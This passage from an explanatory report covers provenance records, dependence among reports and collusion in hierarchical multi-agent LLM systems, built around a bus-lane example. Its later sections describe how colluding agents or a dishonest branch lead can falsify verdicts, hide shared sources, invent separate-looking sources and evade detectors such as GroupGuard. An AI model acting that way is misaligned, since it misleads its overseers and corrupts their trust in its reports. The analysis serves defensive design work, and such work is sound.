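| Branch lead | "Bus lanes cut journey times by a fifth." | Worker 1's report | A cause added | Passage found in R1 |
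| Chief | "The claim is true." | The lead's message | Reduced to a verdict | Not checked |

With this record, the chief can go back to the original passage and find the dates the worker left out. The verification status has to state what someone checked. Here the lead confirmed only that the passage appears in the press release, not that it justifies the claim or that the department made a fair comparison.

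Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish derivation from support. A text derives from a passage if an agent produced it by copying, summarising or otherwise transforming that passage. The passage supports the text if it gives a good enough reason to accept the text. The lead's sentence derives from R1, but R1 doesn't support the statement that the bus lanes caused the change.

### Four reports, two evidence roots

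Suppose four workers now report that the claim is true, and their records show the following:

- Worker 1 read the press release.
- Worker 2 received Worker 1's report and rewrote it.
- Workers 3 and 4 separately read a survey by a passenger group that had timed the buses itself.

The four reports have two evidence roots, the press release and the survey. How much this helps the chief depends on how much of the provenance record it receives. Bara distinguishes four levels of information, and the table applies them to this example. The table assumes that the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, that each report is right 70% of the time, and that errors in the two roots are unrelated. Each range covers the possibilities, from exact copying to full independence, that the chief's information does not rule out.

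| What the chief receives | What it learns | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Four workers agree | 0.70 to 0.967 |
| Reports and their roots | Two reports come from each root | 0.845 to 0.967 |
| The full derivation graph | Worker 2 used only Worker 1's report, while Workers 3 and 4 each read the survey | 0.845 to 0.927 |
| The graph and a model of dependence | How often sources mislead and workers misread | 0.871 |

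With only the reports, the chief can't rule out that all four are copies of one another. If it also has their roots, it can count at least two of the reports as independent, which justifies a confidence of 0.845. But it still can't tell whether two reports on the same root are copies or separate readings.

The derivation graph shows what each agent used to write its report. For the first pair, this is enough to conclude that Worker 2's report adds no evidence, provided that Worker 2 had no other relevant information. Workers 3 and 4 read the survey separately, so their reports together count as somewhere between one and two independent reports.

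To find out how much, the chief needs a model of dependence. Suppose that sources like these support the right answer 75% of the time and that workers misread them 10% of the time, independently of one another. A single report is then right 70% of the time, as before, and multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Two agreeing reports on one source multiply the odds by

(0.75 × 0.9² + 0.25 × 0.1²) / (0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9²) = 0.61 / 0.21 ≈ 2.90.

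Worker 1's report and the two survey reports together therefore give odds of about 6.8 to 1 (2.33 × 2.90), or a probability of 0.871.

Knowing the number of roots matters more as reports accumulate. In Bara's model of numerical reports, with source and reading errors of equal size, 16 reports are equivalent to 1.9 independent reports if they share one root, 3.6 if they have two roots, 6.4 if they have four, and 16 if each has its own.

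A chief can still use an incomplete record. Bara points to an extension of covariance intersection that can use partial knowledge of which errors are shared to be less cautious. In the bus example, if the chief has reason to think the two roots are independent, it might add up the evidence from them and be cautious only about reports that share a root.

### Do agents pass the record on?

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a record survives a chain of five agents. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available Wikipedia evidence could neither confirm nor refute. Each agent had to turn the previous agent's output into a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none received new evidence or any means of verifying the claim.

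Cao and Dou tested each of five small open-weight models in chains where it worked at all five stages. In other chains, the five models took turns in a fixed order. The agents passed on either plain text or a structured record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its transmission history. Cao and Dou ran each claim through every version of the chain three times.

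A small language model then compared each output with the original claim. The table shows the results after the fifth agent.

| Output after five agents | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means the same as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Keeps the claim but adds to it | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
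| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Average share of details without support | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

In the mixed text-only chain, 79% of outputs still had their original meaning after three agents, but only 42% did after the fourth, which ran Mistral. Because the order of the agents never changed, the experiment can't show whether Mistral caused the drop or whether any model would have done as badly in that position.

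Cao and Dou also measured how often agents preserved the record itself. An output passed if it met five conditions:

1. It was in the required format and included the claim.
2. It gave the same support status that the agent had received.
3. It named the same source.
4. It kept the same evidence.
5. It updated the transmission history correctly.

When one model worked at every stage, between 84% and 94% of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chain, the pass rates at the five stages were 100%, 100%, 99.7%, 64.6% and 99.9%. The test compares each output only with what that agent was given, so a record can fail at the fourth stage and still pass at the fifth. At most 64.6% of the mixed chains can have passed at every stage. For the chains with one model, the share could be anywhere from 52% to 84%.

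The record's contents may not be the only reason the claims stayed stable. The structured format put the claim in its own field, which an agent could copy, while agents in the text-only chains had to write a summary. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, so a field for the claim alone might have produced much of the improvement.

The tests also didn't include branching chains. A branch lead has to merge several reports and keep the source of each, which is harder than passing on one claim. If the lead drops some roots, the chief can't count them correctly. The method also doesn't check or stop claims. An unsupported claim that arrives unchanged is still unsupported, though the chief can now see its status.

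### Grading each transmitter

A chief may also want to know how reliable the agents in a record are. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a method from Islamic scholarship for this purpose. Hadiths are reports of what the prophet Muhammad said or did, passed from person to person in long chains. Scholars judged a hadith by the reliability of every person in its chain, and examined its content separately.

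Raja applies the same approach to sources, programs, models and people that handle a claim:

1. Each transmitter receives a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject area, based on tests and audits. A new version of a model starts without a grade.
2. The chain receives the grade of its worst transmitter. If a step is missing from the record, the chain can't rank above weak.
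3. A separate check looks for contradictions between the claim and what the system already holds.
4. The chain's grade and the content check together determine whether the system uses the claim, sends it to a human reviewer or holds it back.

A second chain can raise a claim's grade only if it shares no transmitter, model family or original source with the first. Hadith scholars used the term *madār* for a narrator through whom apparently separate chains all passed, and they gave less weight to agreement among those chains. The transport department has this role in the bus example.

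Using the worst grade ignores the length of the chain. If three agents each pass on 90% of claims accurately and err independently, only 73% of claims get through without an error, yet the chain gets the same grade as a chain with only one such agent. Raja acknowledges a version of this problem for claims that pass through the same transmitter twice.

Raja tested the method on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, using simulated transmitters. Four of these had error rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%, and a program corrupted statements at those rates, for example by changing a digit or removing a "not". The grading procedure ranked the first three correctly but never graded the fourth, which was the worst. Raja attributes this to the fourth transmitter handling too few of the statements used for grading. That is hard to reconcile with the test as described, which assigned transmitters to statements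 uniformly at random.

The system held back all 4,057 test statements (29% of the test set) that had passed through a rejected transmitter. Most of them were probably sound, since that transmitter corrupted only 15% of what it handled. The system approved no corrupted statements, but it approved only 4.8% of statements overall because its simple content check was inconclusive for most sentences. Raja therefore couldn't compare its error rate with that of another system that approved as many.

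The test shows that software can apply the rules, but it doesn't show that an agent's past grade predicts its next mistake, because no real agents passed on the statements and Raja has not tried the method in a live system.

### What existing systems record

Most systems record only part of what a chief would need. Wang and colleagues found that logging tools capture events such as tool calls and messages, but often omit which source supported which claim. Citation checkers mostly test whether retrieved documents support a final answer, so they miss what happened when one agent summarised another's report. Security tools trace whether untrusted text affects a sensitive action, but often don't check whether that text supports any claim.

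None of the 25 entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue of benchmarks tests a complete record, from the evidence through tools, memory and intermediate claims to the final answer. Wang and colleagues found their material by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed systems that do more.

Entries in a provenance record differ in reliability. Software can automatically log that a worker opened a page, but a person or model has to judge afterwards whether the page supports the claim. The least reliable entries are an agent's own statements about what it used, including its citations. If Worker 3 had read both the survey and the press release but cited only the survey, a record based on citations would show one root instead of two.

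An automatic log would show that Worker 3 had opened both documents, but not which of them affected its verdict. To find out, a developer would have to rerun the worker without one of the documents, much like rerunning it without its peers' messages. Wang and colleagues advise developers who need such answers to do reruns and check whether the sources support the verdict, because more detailed logs can't replace either.

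The descriptions of the systems they compare do not establish that any of them protects its records against later changes. Such protection matters if someone has a reason to falsify the records.

### What an honest record leaves open

Even when every entry is correct, two different roots can share an unrecorded cause. Suppose the passenger group had timed its buses in the same two weeks as the department. The record would still list two roots, but the school holidays would make both misleading, and the second would add little to the first. A chief might notice this if the record included the dates. If a worker had relied on the transport blog, which never mentions the press release, the chief would have no such clue, and an honestly kept record would list the blog as a third root.

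Bara gives two more cases: datasets that sample the same population and sensors exposed to the same interference. A record can establish that two reports share a source, but can't prove that they don't.

A model's training is also a source, but it doesn't appear in a list of documents. If four workers run on one model that has learned that bus lanes usually speed up buses, all four may accept a weak claim for that reason, even though their records show different roots. A record can also understate what a report contributes, because the graph doesn't show anything Worker 2 added from its training while rewriting Worker 1's report. Recording which model each worker ran on would help with the first problem by showing which workers might share learned assumptions.

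A provenance record can show which reports share a root, but not how much to discount them. Bara describes a method by Wu (2026) that puts such reports in one group and discounts them with the effective-number formula. To use the formula, someone has to measure the correlation between the reports' errors. Bara's memo experiments showed that assuming too low a correlation leads to overconfidence even when the roots are known.

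Finally, some sources can't be disclosed. Wang and colleagues warn that records may contain passwords, private documents and personal data, and recommend keeping less of this material and controlling who can read it. Bara gives the example of a journalist who wants to show that two reports come from separate sources without identifying either. Cryptography might make this possible by letting each party commit to a hidden list of roots and then prove that the lists don't overlap, but Bara leaves the design to future work. If the proof revealed nothing else, the chief would learn that the two roots were different but not that both had timed the buses in August.

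## What changes when workers collude?

The earlier sections mostly assume that workers report honestly, even when they make the same mistakes. Collusion is coordination among agents to make the system reach an answer that its honest evidence does not support. It could happen if an outsider plants instructions in several workers, or if the workers have different owners, some of whom want a particular answer. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, expects malicious agents to become more common as agents move onto networks that anyone can join.

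Workers that share a model or a source by accident tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a developer can use questions with known answers to measure their dependence on one another. Colluders can answer those questions honestly and coordinate only on a single target claim, so their past votes would look like those of any other workers. They can also word their reports differently and cite different pages, which defeats the checks for similar text and shared sources.

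Colluders can also pick claims that honest workers find difficult. Suppose each honest worker is wrong 40% of the time on such claims, independently of the others. A majority vote of nine honest workers is wrong 27% of the time. If two of them are replaced by colluders who always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong 58% of the time.

### How many colluders does it take?

Suppose first that honest workers are always right. In a flat vote among nine workers, colluders need five votes to win. If three branch leads each pass on the majority verdict of three workers, four colluders are enough, with two in each of two branches.

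A third level of voting makes this worse. With 27 workers, nine branch leads could report to three senior leads, who report to the chief. Colluders need two of the three senior leads to pass on the wrong verdict, which takes two wrong branches under each and two colluders in each of those branches. The total is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 colluders out of 27, whereas a flat vote would take 14. Each extra level triples the number of workers but only doubles the number of colluders needed, so the share of workers who must collude falls from 44% with two levels to 30% with three and 20% with four.

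These numbers hold only if the colluders are in the right branches. If a program assigned workers to branches at random, four colluders among nine would control two branches only 21% of the time. Eight among 27 would succeed about once in a thousand assignments. Random assignment can make the hierarchy safer than a flat vote, because five colluders among nine always win a flat vote but control two branches only 79% of the time. A developer should therefore keep workers from choosing their branch or learning who else is in it.

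Honest workers also make mistakes, which reduces the number of colluders needed. The table assumes that each honest worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and that colluders always vote for the wrong answer. In the last column, the colluders are in the branches where they do the most damage.

| Colluders among nine workers | Final answer wrong, flat vote | Final answer wrong, three branch verdicts |
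|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Two colluders among nine workers raise the error rate of a flat vote from 2% to 15%, because the wrong answer then wins a majority if at least three of the seven honest workers make a mistake.

### One dishonest branch lead

A single branch lead can do as much damage as several colluding workers. It can report the wrong verdict regardless of what its workers found, or report that none of them judged a true claim to be true. Either lie has the same effect as a shared failure that misleads every worker in one branch. With the same 20% error rate for the other workers, the final answer is wrong 20% of the time if the chief counts the leads' verdicts and 34% of the time if it adds up the worker counts they report.

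Counts are better than verdicts when leads are honest, and they raise the number of colluding workers needed from four to five. But they give a dishonest lead more power. If the chief doesn't know how many workers each branch has, a lead could claim the support of workers that don't exist.

A lead can also change the outcome with a smaller lie. Moving one vote from the right side to the wrong side would reverse most 5–4 results and raise the error rate from 2.0% to 8.2%. The chief would see nothing unusual in a report that two of three workers agreed, rather than all three.

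One defence is to let the chief check each worker's own verdict. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested a similar defence in teams whose members send a coordinator part of a language model's internal memory and a short text. Each sender attached a code computed from the message and a secret key. The coordinator accepted all 774 unaltered messages and rejected all 295 that had changed after sending.

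In a hierarchy, workers could attach such codes to their verdicts, as long as the leads didn't hold the keys. A lead could then no longer alter a verdict unnoticed, and a chief that knew how many verdicts to expect would notice if any were missing. The code proves only who sent a message and that nobody changed it. As Brito and Baquero point out, it doesn't protect against a malicious sender. A dishonest lead could also mislead its workers before they reach their verdicts, for instance by giving all three the same false document.

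### Looking for groups that support one another

Another approach is to look for colluders in how agents talk to one another. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five agents, two of which colluded. Each group used one of three open-weight models and discussed general-knowledge, mathematics and programming questions for up to three rounds.

In groups where every agent could read every other agent's messages, colluders made the group choose a wrong answer in 43% to 54% of cases on average, depending on the model and the kind of collusion. Two malicious agents that did not coordinate succeeded in 27% to 47% of cases. The gap was largest for Qwen3-32B, where the best collusive attack succeeded 52% of the time and the best uncoordinated one 33%. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the rates were closer, at 54% and 47%. The malicious agents' instructions also differed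 between the two conditions, so coordination may not explain the whole gap.

GroupGuard, the defence that Tao and colleagues propose, works in three stages:

1. An auditor model labels each message as support, criticism or plain information, and records who sent it to whom. A program then calculates suspicion scores from this record.
2. Agents with high scores answer multiple-choice questions designed to expose colluders. The program chooses the questions that best separated malicious from honest agents in simulations where it knew which were which.
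3. If an agent fails this test, the program permanently stops its messages from reaching the others.

The suspicion score for a group that tries to create a false consensus combines two quantities. For a group of k agents, they are

loyalty = support among members / (k × (k − 1))

aggression = criticism of outsiders / (k × number of outsiders),

and the score is the average of the two. Suppose each message counts as one, two agents in a team of five endorse each other twice, and each criticises all three outsiders once. Their loyalty is 4/2 = 2, their aggression is 6/6 = 1, and their score is 1.5.

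Two honest workers could easily get the same score. If both noticed that the press release compared a holiday week with a term-time week, they would support each other and criticise everyone who accepted the claim. GroupGuard needs its second stage because the score measures how agents behave towards one another, not whether they are right. For one kind of collusion, adding the test questions raised detection accuracy from 63% to 83%.

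GroupGuard's average detection accuracy was between 71% and 88% across the three models and three kinds of collusion. It was more accurate than G-Safeguard, an earlier method, in eight of nine comparisons, but by at most 2.4 percentage points. Its main advantage is that, unlike G-Safeguard, it does not need labelled examples of attacks for training.

Tao and colleagues also report that between 71% and 90% of the agents GroupGuard flagged were colluders, and that it caught between 75% and 98% of all colluders. In a middle case, 80% of flagged agents are colluders and GroupGuard catches 90% of colluders. With two colluders and three honest agents, it would then catch 1.8 colluders and wrongly flag 0.45 honest agents on average, giving each honest agent a 15% chance of permanent exclusion. Across the full set of results, that chance is between 7% and 20%, if the published rates count individual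 agents.

That may be acceptable when two of five agents are known to be malicious, but collusion is probably much rarer in normal use. If one group in a hundred contained two colluders and the 15% rate applied everywhere, GroupGuard would exclude about 75 honest agents for every two colluders. The rate could be lower in groups without colluders, since GroupGuard would have fewer hostile exchanges to misclassify. A developer could also make exclusion temporary or have a person review it.

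The evidence that the method works in larger groups is weak. Tao and colleagues list accuracies of 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0% for groups of 20 with GroupGuard. These are identical to the average detection rates they give for one model in groups of five, so it is unclear what the figures measure.

GroupGuard also depends on observing interactions between the colluders. Tao and colleagues assume that malicious agents coordinate through the group's public conversation, and they acknowledge that more adaptive colluders might imitate normal behaviour. Workers in a hierarchy may never exchange messages. If an outsider told two workers in different branches to call the bus claim true, the auditor would have no endorsements or criticism to record.

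### A rumour supported only by true statements

Colluders can also stay outside the hierarchy and influence what honest workers read. In the earlier experiment with feeds of true posts that hinted at a rumour, a coordinated group of agents prepared the posts and published them under several identities. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first reported the experiment, which covered six news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo.

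Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours. Acceptance ranged from 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 92% for Claude 3 Haiku. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77% when the coordinated group prepared the posts and 27% when a single agent did. The two procedures also differed in their instructions and number of model calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination.

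In a later paper on the same experiment, Hu and colleagues report that a majority vote of five readers accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that also saw the original posts accepted 57.7% to 69.5%, so access to the posts helped only a little. The judge was a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and a stronger one might have done better.

Weighting the readers by confidence would probably not have solved the problem. In 56 of 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended in acceptance after the reader reported a confidence of 0.8 or more.

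An accepted rumour could have been true, since the set included rumours that the original dataset marked as unverified. The mistake was to treat the rumours as established when the posts did not provide enough support. The experiment was also a simulation, and Hu and colleagues note that it left out things that affect real platforms, such as ranking algorithms and users who post objections.

The colluder counts in the earlier table do not apply here, because every worker is honest. Checking each post would not help either, since every post is true. A provenance record might make the problem worse by listing each publishing account as a separate root.

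Hu and colleagues tried a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would be enough to establish the claim. If the posts strongly promote a claim but no single post is enough, the monitor warns the reader, which may also answer "uncertain". This raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But 158 of the 238 claims in the test were rumours, so a reader that accepted no claims would have been right 66% of the time. With the monitor, the models' best results were between 68% and 77%.

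Much of the improvement could therefore come from accepting fewer claims of any kind. The monitor found a sufficient post for only 39% of well-supported claims presented in the same style, partly because it does not combine evidence from several posts. In the bus example, it could miss a sound objection that depends on both the dates in the press release and the school calendar.

### Medians and other robust rules

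Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including by sending false information or coordinating with other faulty components. They have developed aggregation rules, the simplest of which is the median, that limit how far a minority of such components can move the result.

Suppose nine workers estimate how much journey times fell, and the true figure is zero. Five honest workers report −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2%, and four colluders report 20%. The average is 8.9%, and the colluders could push it as high as they liked by reporting larger numbers. The median, the fifth value in order, is 2%, and it would stay there even if the colluders reported 1,000%. If five of the nine workers colluded, the median would be whatever they chose.

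An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest reports, but that range may be wide. If the honest workers had reported −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10%, the same four colluders would have moved the median to 10%.

The geometric median extends the idea to reports that contain several numbers. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. Jo uses it in DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents answer a question and others score each answer on five criteria. The system uses the geometric median to combine the scores for each answer, then chooses the answer with the highest result.

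Jo tested the system on one question with ten answers, one of them malicious. Eight honest evaluators scored the answers alongside colluding evaluators, which gave the malicious answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six colluders but chose the malicious one with seven, although honest evaluators were still a majority.

Seven colluding reports can outweigh eight honest ones because each report pulls the geometric median towards itself with equal force, however far away it is. The seven identical reports pull with a combined force of seven, but the eight honest ones reach a force of eight only if they all pull in the same direction. When honest evaluators disagree about which criteria an answer meets, their pulls partly cancel and can total less than seven. This can't happen when each report is a single number, because every honest score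 lies on the same side of the colluders' extreme score. With seven colluders, an ordinary median of the total scores Jo lists would still have favoured the best correct answers over the malicious one, by 66 to 39.

This was also an easy case, because the malicious answer showed clear signs of tampering and honest evaluators gave it low scores. Jo acknowledges that a more plausible malicious answer would be harder to defeat. In an earlier step, one honest but incorrect answer received a combined score of 83.0, just below the winner's 88.2.

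Jo assumes that honest agents' answers follow a known distribution and are never wildly wrong. This assumption is less plausible when agents share mistakes. If all the honest workers in the bus example had trusted the press release, their median estimate would have been about 20% even without colluders. If only two of five honest workers had trusted it, adding three colluders would have put five of the eight reports far from the truth. A robust rule therefore needs most reports to be close to the truth, which is a stronger condition than most workers being honest.

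Correlated mistakes don't always help colluders, though. Suppose honest workers are each wrong 20% of the time but always err together. A flat vote of nine is then wrong 20% of the time with anywhere from zero to four colluders. If the honest workers erred independently, the vote would be wrong 2% of the time with no colluders and 67% of the time with four. Correlation makes the vote more accurate when there are four colluders because they need only one honest worker to err, and that happens less often when the honest workers all err together.

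Robust rules can also suppress a correct report. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest agent may be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not. They examined 21 questions that their teams had answered correctly, with the evidence divided among several agents. Removing one essential agent's contribution changed the answer to 10 of them. If one of nine workers has timed the buses and reports no change while the others repeat the press release, the median will be the press release's figure, just as it would be if the lone worker were lying.

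A chief cannot distinguish these two cases by how far a report is from the others. It could instead ask the outlying worker for evidence and have a verifier check it. For example, a worker that timed the buses can supply times and dates, which the verifier can compare with the operator's records.

### What agents gain by hiding a source

Aggregation rules also affect what agents have reason to report. Bara observes that if a chief gives more weight to independent evidence, an agent gains influence by concealing that it shares a source with others. A coalition gains even more by inventing several sources that appear separate.

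Hiding a shared source can greatly increase the weight of a worker's report, and the increase is larger the more carefully the chief discounts shared sources. In Bara's model of numerical reports, with equal source and reading errors, nine reports from one source count as 1.8 independent reports, or 0.2 each. If a worker hid the common source, its report would count as one full report, five times as much.

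Rewarding agreement also gives workers a reason to copy each other. Suppose a system gives a worker one point whenever its verdict matches a colleague's, and each worker is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, they agree 58% of the time, so each expects 0.58 points per claim. If one copies the other, they always agree, so each gets one point per claim and the copier does no work.

More sophisticated schemes, known as peer prediction, reward reports that carry information about other agents' reports. They are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and they assume that honest observers of the same fact will give related reports. Bara cites a 2019 scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck and warns that copying also makes reports related. A scheme that doesn't distinguish copying from honest observation can therefore reward copying.

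Incentives matter for language-model agents even if they don't want money. If a developer rewards workers during training for matching the majority, training will favour whatever produces a match, including copying. If the reward instead depends on citing sources that no other worker cites, training may favour leaving out shared sources or citing irrelevant ones.

Rewarding workers for accuracy on a sample of claims with trusted answers avoids rewarding agreement itself and gives them a reason to look for better evidence, but colluders can still be accurate on most claims and lie about one. Logs that workers can't edit make it harder to hide a source, but a coalition can still publish the same false figure on several websites and have each worker open a different one. Bara leaves open how to design a system in which no agent gains by misreporting where its evidence came from.
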